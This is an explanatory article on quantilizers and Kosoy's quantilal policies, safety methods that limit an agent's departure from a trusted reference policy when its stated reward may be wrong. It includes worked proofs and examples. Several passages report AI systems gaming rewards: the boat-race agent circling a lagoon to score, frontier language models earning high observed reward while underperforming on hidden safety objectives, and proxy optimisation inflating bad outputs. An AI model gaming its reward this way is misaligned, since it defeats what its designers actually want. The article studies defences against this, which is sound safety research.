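# Quantilal policies in Markov decision processes: guaranteed value against a bounded adversary and the parameter that sets its budget

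## Markov decision processes, mis-stated rewards and reference policies

A quantilal policy is a way of acting over many steps when the reward that a designer has written down may be wrong. The stated reward is a proxy that tracks what the designer wants in ordinary circumstances but can depart from it elsewhere. Strong optimisation tends to lead an agent to states where the reward is overstated, because those states look better than they are. A quantilal policy limits the damage by using a reference policy that people already trust, such as the way a human does the same job. The assumption is that the stated reward is roughly right, on average, over the situations that the reference policy brings about. Among all the ways of acting, the quantilal policy has the best guaranteed result against every pattern of hidden error that fits this assumption.

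Quantilal policies build on the "quantilizer", which Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 for single choices. A quantilizer draws at random from the top-ranked fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the top-ranked action. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. It also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) tried quantilization on sequential problems, assuming a cap on the number of states with a wrong reward. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, defined quantilal policies using a different assumption, a cap on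 how much the reference policy loses from the errors. By 12 April of that year, in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, Kosoy (2018) was improving the algorithm for finding one. Quantile Markov decision processes, which *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies, are a different subject, in which the agent maximises a percentile of its total reward instead of the mean.

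### How a stated reward goes wrong

The standard example of a mis-stated reward comes from a boat-racing game. Everitt and colleagues recount that Amodei and Clark trained an agent on the game, whose score was a fair measure of racing for anyone who was trying to race. The agent found that it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

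*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which a generator produces three possible outputs with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true quality with a spurious feature that is strong in the third output, and it scores the outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy is informative over the generator's usual outputs, since it ranks the first above the second and the third rarely appears. But an optimiser picks the third because it has the highest proxy score, and average true quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

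Ordinary checks can miss a mis-stated reward. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a language model that produces a bad output with small probability ε. A bad output has a true reward of −1 but a proxy reward of +γ, while good outputs get 0 from both. On the model's own samples, the proxy overstates the true reward by only ε(1+γ) on average, or 0.02 if ε is 0.01 and γ is 1. Training against the proxy multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^(βγ), where β measures the optimisation pressure. With the same ε and γ, and β = 10, the share of bad outputs rises from 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

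*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports frontier models that, without task-specific training, earn high observed reward in simple test environments while underperforming on hidden safety objectives. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which random or simple behaviour is safe but highly competent pursuit of a slightly wrong objective is catastrophic. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives results that are both safe and valuable. This supports optimising partway, but leaves open how far to go and in which direction to hold back.

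### Why a reference policy

Everitt and colleagues prove that some assumption about the errors is unavoidable. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that any observed reward could correspond to any true reward. Then for every world there is a second world with identical observations, in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r. No agent can tell the two apart, and the more reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. The worst-case regret of any policy (its shortfall from the best policy in hindsight) is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

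Everitt and colleagues reject the simplest assumption, that the stated reward is never off by more than some small amount in any state, because all their examples violate it; the lagoon's reward is wrong by nearly as much as a reward can be. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject it too, and their account of how proxies arise suggests a replacement. A designer usually pictures a range of normal behaviour and writes a reward that works over that range. In their traffic simulation, where a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because the two are correlated under typical human driving. Once an agent optimises speed directly, that correlation breaks down and commutes get worse than under the human-like policy.

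So a better assumption weights each error by how often the reference policy encounters it. This allows an enormous error in a state that the policy almost never visits, but rules out a moderate one in a state where it spends half its time. Laidlaw and colleagues express this as a correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, while Kosoy limits the expected loss. Both need a measure of how much time a policy spends in each state.

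### States, policies and discounting

A finite Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent is in a state s, receives the reward R(s), takes an action a, and moves to a next state s′ with probability T(s′|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. An initial distribution ζ₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. Many papers attach rewards to pairs of states and actions instead. Everitt and colleagues note that this makes little formal difference, because a larger set of states can also record the action.

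A policy π gives the probability of each action in each situation. Policies differ in what they take into account:

- A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far ("circle until five targets are down, then race").
- A Markov policy uses only the current state and the number of the step ("race for a hundred steps, then circle").
- A stationary policy uses only the current state.

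Any of these can be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised.

Later steps count for less. Step n, counting from 0, has weight (1−λ)λ^n, where the discount parameter λ lies between 0 and 1 (most of the literature writes γ for it). With λ = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on. They sum to 1, so the value of a policy is a weighted average of rewards and stays on the same scale as R. If a run ends after each step with probability 1−λ, the weight of step n is also the probability that the run ends there.

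### Occupancy

The occupancy Z_π(s) is the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s:

Z_π(s) = Σ_n (1−λ)λ^n · Pr(the state at step n is s, under π)

The shares sum to 1 over the states. Their use is that they turn a long, branching future into a short list of numbers. The expected reward at step n is the sum over states of Pr(the state at step n is s) times R(s). To get the value of the policy, multiply by the weight of step n and add up over all steps. The order of the two sums does not matter, and when the sum over steps comes first, the factor in front of each R(s) is exactly Z_π(s). Hence

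expected reward of π = Σ_s Z_π(s) R(s).

The same formula holds for any other function of the state, including the true reward and the hidden error. It also holds for policies with memory, whose occupancy is well defined, as *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves.

For a stationary policy there is no need to add up infinitely many steps, because occupancy obeys a balance equation. The share of a state is its share of the starting weight plus λ times what flows in from elsewhere:

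Z_π(s′) = (1−λ)ζ₀(s′) + λ Σ_s Z_π(s) Σ_a π(a|s) T(s′|s,a)

Take a toy version of the boat race with two states, the course and the lagoon. The boat starts on the course, and λ is 0.8. On the course the pilot can race on or turn into the lagoon; in the lagoon the pilot can circle or leave. Every manoeuvre succeeds. The reference policy σ is a human pilot who turns in with probability 1/8 at each step and, once inside, leaves with probability 1/4. Write x for Z_σ(lagoon). The boat never starts in the lagoon, so the balance equation reads

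x = 0.8 × [(1−x) × 1/8 + x × 3/4] = 0.1 + 0.5x,

which gives x = 0.2. The human pilot spends a fifth of the discounted time in the lagoon and four fifths on the course. A policy that turns in at once and circles for ever is on the course only at step 0, which has weight 0.2, so its lagoon share is 0.8.

Suppose the stated reward is 0.5 on the course and 1 in the lagoon, but the true reward of the lagoon is 0.

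| Policy | Share on course | Share in lagoon | Stated value | True value | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Human pilot (σ) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Turn in and circle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The policy with the highest stated value has the lowest true value. Its lagoon share is four times the human pilot's, so its hidden loss is also four times as large, regardless of the size of the error in the lagoon. We can therefore bound a loss without knowing where it comes from.

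Some divisions of time are unattainable. Here the boat starts outside the lagoon, so no policy can achieve a lagoon share above 0.8. In general, according to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attainable occupancies form a convex set with flat faces, its corners correspond to deterministic policies, and every reward is a linear function on the set. A linear function reaches its maximum at some corner, so an agent that trusts its reward never needs to randomise.

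### A game against the errors

An agent that distrusts its reward may need to. The natural tool is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that an agent must choose between route A, with stated reward 4, and route B, with stated reward 3. An adversary may subtract 3 from A or 1 from B. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Penalty on A | Penalty on B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes A | 1 | 4 |
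| Agent takes B | 3 | 2 |

An agent that commits to a single action can count on only 1 from A or 2 from B. If it instead takes A with probability 1/4 and B otherwise, it gets 2.5 on average whichever penalty the adversary picks, and no other mix guarantees as much. This best guarantee is called the worst-case or maximin value of the game. The adversary can also hold the agent to an average of 2.5 by choosing each penalty half the time. These two numbers agree because of the minimax theorem. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every finite zero-sum game, the most that one player can guarantee with randomisation equals the least to which the other can hold that player. Later versions cover games like Kosoy's, where both sides have infinitely many options.

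The penalties in the table also fit a reference policy. A traveller who takes A one time in four loses 0.75 on average under either penalty. The agent's safest mix is the same as the traveller's, because A's extra stated reward of 1 is too small to justify the added exposure to loss.

The adversary need not correspond to anyone. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) call the adversary in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* "imagined", and ours is too. We assume an opponent who picks the worst error so that the guarantee covers all the errors at once. The resulting policy is more cautious than most real errors require, since mistakes in a reward are seldom arranged to do the most harm.

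In Kosoy's game, the agent knows the transition probabilities T, the stated reward R, the initial distribution, the discount parameter, the occupancy Z_σ of the reference policy σ, and an assumed upper bound η on that policy's expected hidden loss. Methods with uncertain transitions belong to a separate family. The agent does not know the penalty function P, which assigns each state a non-negative penalty. The adversary chooses P so that its expectation under σ is at most 1, and the agent then receives R − ηP. In the boat example, η = 0.2 and P(lagoon) = 5 reproduce the true reward exactly. The human pilot's occupancy of the lagoon is 0.2, so the expectation of P is 0.2 × 5 = 1, and the penalty lowers the lagoon's reward by η × 5 = 1, to 0. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a similar setup, in which the proxy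 and the reference policy are given and the true reward is hidden.

Some of the quantities treated as known are less certain than others. An observer can estimate Z_σ by watching the reference policy, without understanding why the pilot turns in. The same observations can't be used to estimate η, because the hidden loss is by definition missing from the stated reward, so someone has to set η by judgement. Penalties can only lower the reward. If a state is better than its stated reward, the guarantee still holds, though the agent may not visit that state.

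## Quantilization for a single choice

In a single choice, the shortest possible decision process, the agent takes one action a and receives a stated utility U(a). A policy π assigns each action a probability π(a). The reference policy σ also assigns each action a probability, such as the share of people who choose it.

### The q-quantilizer

A q-quantilizer, where q is greater than 0 and at most 1, samples from the top fraction q of the reference distribution σ, ranked by stated utility. It goes through the actions from highest utility to lowest, giving each action a the probability σ(a)/q as long as the total stays within 1. The first action that would push the total above 1 gets the remaining probability, and every later action gets 0.

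Suppose a trading system must pick one of four plans. The stated utility is profit, and the reference probabilities come from the habits of human traders. The last three columns give the probabilities that three quantilizers assign to each plan.

| Plan | Stated utility | Human traders (σ) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner the market | 10 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
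| Speculate | 4 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Rebalance | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected stated utility | | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7 |

Cornering the market and speculating together make up exactly the top fifth of human choices, so with q = 0.2 each becomes five times as likely. With q = 0.1, multiplying the probability of speculating by ten would give 1.5, but only 0.5 is left after cornering the market, so speculating gets 0.5.

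When several plans tie in utility at the cut-off, a quantilizer needs a rule for dividing the remaining probability among them. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, follows Taylor in ordering these plans arbitrarily. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability in proportion to the plans' reference probabilities. Both rules give the same expected stated utility and the same worst-case bound.

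At q = 1 the quantilizer copies σ. As q shrinks, its choice approaches the best action that σ ever takes, but it never takes an action to which σ gives probability zero, however high that action's stated utility. In the trading example it reaches this limit at q = 0.05, where it always corners the market, and smaller values of q change nothing.

A system can act this way without the full list of probabilities by drawing actions from σ, computing the utility of each, and taking the first that meets the cut-off. This needs about 1/q draws on average, or 100 for q = 0.01, and the system also has to estimate the cut-off. Drawing and scoring whole plans can take a lot of computation. *Quantilization*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

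MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of "satisficing", which means settling for an option that is good enough. One objection to satisficing is that a satisficer might build a maximiser and let it decide, since the maximiser's results would be good enough. A quantilizer rarely does this if the reference policy almost never does. If human traders delegate this way once in a million choices, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in ten thousand.

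### The limit on hidden costs

That last figure relies on a general property: no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it is under σ. Actions above the cut-off have probability exactly σ(a)/q, and actions below it have probability 0. The action at the cut-off gets a remainder, which can't exceed σ(a)/q, because a larger remainder would have had room for the full portion. So for every action,

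π(a) ≤ σ(a)/q.

Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the stated utility leaves out. Let k be its average under σ. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ_a π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ_a σ(a) c(a) = k/q.

This is Taylor's guarantee. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times. The step from the first line to the second requires that costs are never negative, so the result changes if hidden effects can also be good.

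Carey calls a reference distribution "k-adequate" if its expected hidden loss is at most k, and gives a reason to expect this of human demonstrations. A teacher may leave a requirement out of the stated utility, but still has to respect it when demonstrating the task. In the trading example, traders who care about market stability might never mention it, but would seldom do anything that threatens it. This argument supports a small k only if the demonstrators avoid the harm, which they may not do if they cause it regularly without noticing.

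The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the costs. Suppose k = 0.5 and the whole hidden cost falls on cornering the market. Traders choose that plan 5 per cent of the time, so a cost of 10 gives them the required average of 0.5. The 0.2-quantilizer chooses it 25 per cent of the time and loses 2.5 on average, which is five times the traders' average and equal to the bound.

The same construction shows that any policy with this guarantee must obey the ratio limit. If a policy takes some action more than 1/q times as often as σ does, an adversary can put all the loss on that action and push the policy's expected loss above k/q. If σ never takes the action, the adversary can make the loss there arbitrarily large without changing σ's average, so the policy's expected loss has no limit.

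Carey points out a consequence for methods that combine imitation with optimisation, many of which choose the action with the highest weighted sum of stated reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. When actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, a smooth reference distribution gives each exact action probability zero. A method that picks a single action therefore has no lower limit on its performance, even if that action closely resembles what a human would do. A quantilizer spreads its choice over a range of actions that has positive probability under σ.

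### Taylor's optimality result

Copying σ satisfies the ratio limit π(a) ≤ σ(a)/q for every q, and so do many distributions between σ and the q-quantilizer. Taylor showed that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected stated utility of all policies that satisfy the limit.

The proof is short. Let M be the utility of the action at the cut-off, π_q the quantilizer, and π any other policy within the limit. Consider the sum

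Σ_a (π_q(a) − π(a)) (U(a) − M).

For actions with utility above M, the quantilizer assigns the largest probability allowed, so neither factor is negative. For actions with utility below M, it assigns probability 0, so neither factor is positive and their product is still at least 0. At the cut-off the second factor is 0, so the whole sum is at least 0. Since both policies' probabilities add up to 1, the terms with M cancel and the sum equals the expected utility of π_q minus that of π, which means the quantilizer does at least as well as π.

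Combining this with the cost bound gives a stronger result, which Carey also credits to Taylor. For any policy π, let t be its maximum ratio, which for a single choice is the largest value of π(a)/σ(a) over the actions. An adversary can put the whole hidden cost on the action with that ratio, giving the policy a hidden cost of kt. The policy's stated utility is at most that of the quantilizer with q = 1/t, whose hidden cost is also at most kt. So for any policy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good, and a search for the best guarantee only has to compare values of q.

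With k = 0.5 in the trading example, the 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 7 − 5 = 2, the 0.2-quantilizer 5.5 − 2.5 = 3, and the 0.5-quantilizer 3.4 − 1 = 2.4. Copying the traders guarantees 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7. The 0.2-quantilizer has the best guarantee of the four, ahead of both the bolder 0.1-quantilizer and the two more cautious options.

### A cap or a price on hidden cost

Kosoy gives two ways to choose how strongly to optimize. In both, the hidden cost is ηC, where C is the single-choice counterpart of the penalty function P, so η has the same role as k in Taylor's bound.

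The capped version maximises expected stated utility subject to the expectation of C under π being at most a fixed limit C_max for every allowed C. The worst C is concentrated entirely on the action with the largest ratio, and its expectation under π is t. The condition is therefore equivalent to t ≤ C_max, and by Taylor's result the solution is a quantilizer with q = 1/C_max. C_max must be at least 1, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1 and so their ratios can't all be below 1.

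The priced version has no fixed limit. It maximises the guaranteed value of U − ηC, and because the worst expected C is again t, this amounts to maximising

E_π[U] − ηt,

where E_π[U] is the expected stated utility under π. Each unit of maximum ratio now has a price, η, and the agent raises t only while the gain in stated utility is worth it.

The capped version limits harm to a multiple of whatever harm the reference policy already does, so a designer can set the cap without estimating that harm, but then doesn't know how large the resulting loss might be. The penalty version requires an estimate of the harm in units of utility and gives a guaranteed value in the same units. If η is the average overstatement under σ, as Kosoy suggests, that value is a lower bound on the true result.

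The versions are nearly equivalent, and the trading example shows where they differ. G(t) is the highest stated utility available with maximum ratio at most t. It rises from 2.2 at t = 1 to 3.4 at t = 2, 5.5 at t = 5 and 10 at t = 20, and is linear between these points, with slopes of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.3. An agent penalized η per unit of t increases t while the slope is above η and stops when the slope falls below it. With η = 0.5, it stops at t = 5.

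Every solution of the penalized version also solves the capped version if the cap is set to that solution's maximum ratio. But the 0.1-quantilizer, which solves the capped version with a cap of 10, solves the penalized version only at η = 0.3, where every fraction from 0.05 to 0.2 does equally well. At any other value of η, the agent chooses one of the corners.

Taylor had worked with both ideas before Kosoy. According to the dates on *Quantilization*, Taylor posted the result about a cost limit in September 2015. In January 2016, Taylor presented quantilizers as a defence against Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to fail once somebody optimises it. In this second version, the stated utility may be wrong in either direction, with an average absolute error of at most k under σ. An adversary has no reason to make an action better than its stated utility, so only overstatements matter,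 and the best response is again a quantilizer. Taylor also allowed the agent to do nothing, for a utility of 0, which is better when the guaranteed value is negative.

### The levelling equation

The priced version also has a direct solution. Once the adversary has fixed the hidden costs, the agent does best by taking the action with the highest remaining utility, so the adversary chooses the costs that make this maximum as low as possible.

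To hold the agent to some level v, the adversary must shave every action whose utility is above v down to v. Shaving it further would waste part of the budget, and so would any penalty on an action that is already below v. The cheapest way to reach the level is a penalty of max(U(a) − v, 0) on each action, meaning U(a) − v if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its average under σ may not exceed η. As v falls from the highest utility, this average rises continuously from 0, so the adversary can lower v until

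Σ_a σ(a) max(U(a) − v, 0) = η.

For each positive η, this equation has exactly one solution. Lowering an action's utility uses less of the budget the more rarely σ takes that action. Lowering the utility of cornering the market by 1 uses 0.05 of the budget, compared with 0.5 for holding. Lowering the utility of actions that σ never takes uses none of the budget, so those actions can be left out of the game.

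So far this shows that the agent can't guarantee more than v. To show that it can guarantee v, let q be the total reference probability of the actions with utility above v, and let the agent use the q-quantilizer. It takes each of those actions with probability σ(a)/q, and its worst expected loss is η/q. Its guaranteed value is therefore

(1/q) [Σ_top σ(a) U(a) − η],

where the sum runs over the actions above v. By the levelling equation, η equals the sum of σ(a)(U(a) − v) over the same actions. Subtracting it leaves v times their total probability, which is vq, and dividing by q gives v. Each player can secure v whatever the other does, so v is the value of the game.

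The solution for the trading example depends on how many plans the adversary has to shave.

| Size of η | Plans above v | Fraction q | Guaranteed value v | Guarantee of the same q at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Corner | 0.05 | 10 − 20η | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Corner, speculate | 0.2 | 5.5 − 5η | 3 |
| 0.7 to 1.2 | Corner, speculate, rebalance | 0.5 | 3.4 − 2η | 2.4 |
| Above 1.2 | All four | 1 | 2.2 − η | 1.7 |

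At a boundary, the fractions on both sides and everything between them are equally good. When η is above 1.2, which is the difference between the human traders' average stated utility, 2.2, and the lowest utility on the list, 1, the agent copies the traders. With hidden losses that large, the adversary can push even the most ordinary plan below its stated utility, and the agent gains nothing by departing from σ. If η is above 2.2, the guaranteed value is negative, and an agent with Taylor's option of doing nothing should use it.

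### Checking the solution at η = 0.5

For η = 0.5, try a level between 2 and 4, so that only the top two plans are above it. The levelling equation becomes

0.05(10 − v) + 0.15(4 − v) = 0.5,

which gives v = 3. The adversary takes 7 off cornering the market and 1 off speculating. The average penalty under σ is 0.05 × 7 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.5, which uses up the budget. The remaining utilities are 3, 3, 2 and 1, and no policy can get more than 3 from them.

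The agent uses the 0.2-quantilizer, which corners the market a quarter of the time and speculates otherwise, for an average stated utility of 5.5. If the adversary spends its whole budget on cornering, the penalty is 10, so the agent gets nothing from a quarter of its choices and 4 from the rest, or 3 on average. If the adversary spends it all on speculating instead, the penalty is 0.5/0.15, or about 3.33, which costs the agent 2.5 on average and again leaves 3. Any division of the budget between the two plans also leaves 3, because both are five times as likely as under σ. A penalty on rebalancing or holding would be wasted, since the agent never chooses them.

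Changing these proportions in either direction lowers the guarantee. If the agent corners the market 30 per cent of the time instead of 25, its stated utility rises to 5.8, but that plan is now six times as likely as under σ, and the guarantee falls to 5.8 − 3 = 2.8. If it does so only 20 per cent of the time, speculating becomes the plan with the largest increase over σ, at 5.33 times its reference probability, and the guarantee is about 2.53.

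As in the choice between routes A and B, committing to a single option is worse than randomising. An agent that always corners the market is guaranteed 0, and one that always speculates is guaranteed about 0.67, the most that any fixed plan can guarantee. A comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a post about judging choices by the worst of a set of utility functions, explains that for any particular action, some function in the set drops sharply there, and randomising over a range of actions smooths out the drops.

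## The quantilal policy and its worst case

A complete policy is a single choice, so an agent could in principle rank whole policies or whole courses of events and apply a quantilizer to them. Kosoy gets a better guarantee by further assuming that the hidden cost has the same form as the stated reward. Each state has a fixed penalty, and the cost of a run is the discounted average of the penalties in the states the agent visits.

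### The definition

The guaranteed value of a policy π is

W(π) = inf_P Σ_s Z_π(s) [R(s) − ηP(s)],

where P ranges over all penalty functions with P(s) ≥ 0 in every state and Σ_s Z_σ(s)P(s) ≤ 1. The symbol inf (infimum) means the greatest lower bound. It replaces the minimum because the adversary can sometimes push the value down without end. The quantilum value, QV, is the highest guaranteed value that any policy achieves, and a policy is quantilal relative to σ if it achieves QV.

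The agent first commits to a complete policy, including the probabilities with which it randomises. Its choices may depend on everything that has happened so far in the run. The adversary then looks at the policy and picks P, which stays the same for the whole run, without knowing how the random draws will turn out. The agent never sees the penalties, so it can't learn from early losses which states to avoid.

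The adversary can divide its budget among the states in any way, but it can't change the transition probabilities or make a penalty depend on the step number or earlier events.

The agent may choose any policy π, even one that does not resemble the reference policy σ, which appears in the definition only in the adversary's budget. A measure of distance between the two policies appears in the solution, but only as a result of working out the adversary's best move.

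### The worst penalty for a given policy

Kosoy's Proposition 1 gives the answer. If t is the maximum ratio of π, then

W(π) = Σ_s Z_π(s)R(s) − ηt.

To prove it, suppose for now that σ visits every state that π visits. The stated reward doesn't depend on P, so the adversary only has to make the expected penalty under π as large as possible. Multiplying and dividing each term by Z_σ(s) gives

Σ_s Z_π(s)P(s) = Σ_s [Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)] · Z_σ(s)P(s) ≤ t Σ_s Z_σ(s)P(s) ≤ t.

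The first inequality replaces every ratio with the largest one, which can't lower the sum because no penalty is negative. The second applies the adversary's budget. So the expected penalty under π is at most t, and the expected loss is at most ηt.

The adversary can reach this limit. Let s* be a state where the ratio is largest, and suppose the adversary places a penalty of 1/Z_σ(s*) on s* and zero elsewhere. The expected penalty under σ is Z_σ(s*) × 1/Z_σ(s*) = 1, which is exactly the budget. The expected penalty under π is Z_π(s*)/Z_σ(s*) = t. This completes the proof for policies that visit only states σ visits.

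Kosoy also describes the adversary's ways of spending the full budget as a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle. Each corner is a penalty function that spends the whole budget on one state that σ visits. In the boat race from the first section, the human pilot spends 0.8 of the time on the course and 0.2 in the lagoon, so the corners are a penalty of 1.25 on the course and a penalty of 5 in the lagoon. Every other way of spending the full budget is a weighted average of these two. The loss is linear in P, so one of the corners is always a worst case.

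With η = 0.2, the three policies from that example have these guarantees:

| Policy | Stated value | State with the largest ratio | t | Guaranteed value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always race | 0.5 | Course | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Human pilot (σ) | 0.6 | Both | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turn in and circle | 0.9 | Lagoon | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Here the human pilot's own policy is quantilal. Each 0.1 of lagoon time beyond the pilot's adds 0.05 to the stated value but 0.1 to the worst-case loss, so the guarantee falls by 0.05. Less lagoon time than the pilot's also lowers the guarantee, because the agent gives up stated reward and spends more time on the course than the pilot, which exposes it to a penalty there.

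Always racing has the higher true value, 0.5, but an agent can't know this from the information in the game. A total error of 0.2 under σ is compatible with either a lagoon worth 0 or a course worth 0.25, and the quantilal policy has to do well in both cases.

Kosoy uses Sion's minimax theorem, an extension of von Neumann's, to show that the agent loses nothing by moving first. An adversary that moves first would usually spread its budget, much as it equalizes the utilities in a single choice. In the boat race, it would put 0.5 on the course and 3 in the lagoon, amounts that average exactly 1 under σ. Both states are then worth 0.4, so every policy gets 0.4.

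### The Rényi divergence of order infinity

The natural logarithm of t is the Rényi divergence of order infinity, written D∞(Z_π‖Z_σ). The guaranteed value is therefore the expected stated reward minus η exp D∞(Z_π‖Z_σ), as Kosoy writes it.

Rényi divergences are a family of measures of how far one distribution departs from another. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, define the divergence of P from Q, for an order α that is positive and different from 1, as

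D_α(P‖Q) = [1/(α−1)] ln Σ_i p_i^α q_i^(1−α).

Here P and Q are any two distributions, with probabilities p_i and q_i. As α grows, the terms with the largest ratios p_i/q_i dominate the sum, and in the limit only the maximum ratio is left. In data compression, D∞ is the worst-case regret of using a code built for Q when the data come from P. Suppose someone logs the boat's position with an ideal code built for the human pilot. Each lagoon entry takes log₂(1/0.2) ≈ 2.32 bits, while it would take about 0.32 bits with a code built for the circling boat. The difference is 2 bits, which is log₂ of the maximum ratio, 4.

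As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the states that π visits. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence never falls as its order rises, so D∞ is at least as large as the KL divergence, and it can be far larger. Suppose that σ spends 0.00001 of its time in some state, π spends 0.01 there, and the two policies divide the rest of their time in the same proportions. The KL divergence is only about 0.06, but the maximum ratio is 1,000. With η = 0.001, the adversary can make π lose 1 on average by putting its whole budget on that state.

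The penalty is η times the policy's maximum ratio, not η times the logarithm of that ratio, D∞. A policy with a maximum ratio of 1,000 therefore has a penalty of 1,000η, although its D∞ is only 6.9.

### States that the reference policy never visits

The proof so far does not cover policies that visit states that σ never visits. If Z_σ(s*) = 0 and Z_π(s*) is positive, the adversary can put a penalty of any size M on s* without using its budget, because the penalty adds nothing to the expectation under σ. The agent loses ηM·Z_π(s*), which grows without limit as M does, so the guaranteed value is minus infinity. The formula gives the same value because its ratio has a zero denominator.

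A quantilal policy has zero probability of entering such a state, however high the stated reward. Copying σ is always better, because it has a maximum ratio of 1 and guarantees σ's stated value minus η. QV is therefore at least the smallest reward minus η. It is at most the largest reward, since penalties can't increase it.

Because the rule concerns states, a quantilal policy, unlike a quantilizer, may take an action to which σ gives probability zero, as long as the action leads only to states that σ also reaches. For example, the agent can enter the lagoon in reverse even if the human pilot never has, provided that the boat ends up in the same state as it would after going in forwards. A designer who thinks the manoeuvre itself could do harm has to include the latest action in the state, and the adversary can then penalise the manoeuvre without limit.

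### A lower bound on the true value

So far P has been an imaginary opponent's move. To connect it with the real error, let R* be the true reward of each state, and let η be the average amount by which the stated reward is too high under σ:

η = Σ_s Z_σ(s) max(R(s) − R*(s), 0).

If this is positive, define P(s) as max(R(s) − R*(s), 0)/η. No value of P is negative and its expectation under σ is exactly 1, so the adversary could have chosen it. With this penalty, a state whose reward is overstated drops to its true reward, and the other states keep their stated reward, which is at most the true one. So R − ηP never exceeds R*, and for every policy

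true value of π ≥ Σ_s Z_π(s)[R(s) − ηP(s)] ≥ W(π).

For a quantilal policy, the last term is the quantilum value QV, which is therefore a lower bound on what the policy really achieves. Someone who knows η can compute this bound before the agent acts. The bound also holds if η is larger than the real overstatement, because the adversary doesn't have to use its whole budget. If η is too small, the real error may lie outside the adversary's options and the bound can fail.

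We can also compare the true values of the quantilal policy and the reference policy σ. Let u be the average amount by which the stated reward is too low under σ. The true value of σ is then its stated value minus η plus u. Since QV is at least σ's stated value minus η, the quantilal policy's true value is at least σ's true value minus u. If the stated reward never understates the value of what σ does, the quantilal policy is at least as good as σ. If it does, the agent may give up some of that unrecorded value, such as the value of a pilot spending time keeping the course clear for others, which earns no points.

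### Repeated games and additive penalties

The assumption that penalties add up over states matters most in long runs. Suppose there are ten rounds of equal weight, each with two options, A and B. The reference policy σ tosses a fair coin each round, and the state records only the latest choice. A policy that always takes A spends all its time in state A, while σ spends half its time there, so the policy's maximum ratio over states is 2. Over whole histories, the maximum ratio is 1,024, because ten As in a row have probability 1 under this policy and 1/1,024 under σ.

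The number follows from a property that van Erven and Harremoës call additivity. When rounds are independent, their divergences sum to the divergence of the whole sequence. Each round contributes ln 2, so ten rounds give ln 1,024. In an infinite run the sum is infinite, so a policy that keeps departing from σ in this way has no guarantee if the hidden cost can be any function of the whole history.

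This explains MIRI's report that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose that in each round action A earns 1 and action B earns 0, and that the agent may incur at most twice σ's expected hidden cost. Over ten rounds, a quantilizer over whole sequences samples from the better half of the 1,024 possible sequences and takes A about 6.2 times on average. Over 1,000 rounds it takes A only about 513 times, compared with 500 for a fair coin. But if the hidden cost is the sum of separate costs from each round, the agent can take A every time without exceeding the limit.

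Taylor analysed the same problem with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and σ picks the number uniformly. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 1/8, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1, and it earns 1.875 on average. If it quantilizes the pair instead, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that sum to at least 1.5, and earns about 1.67 on average.

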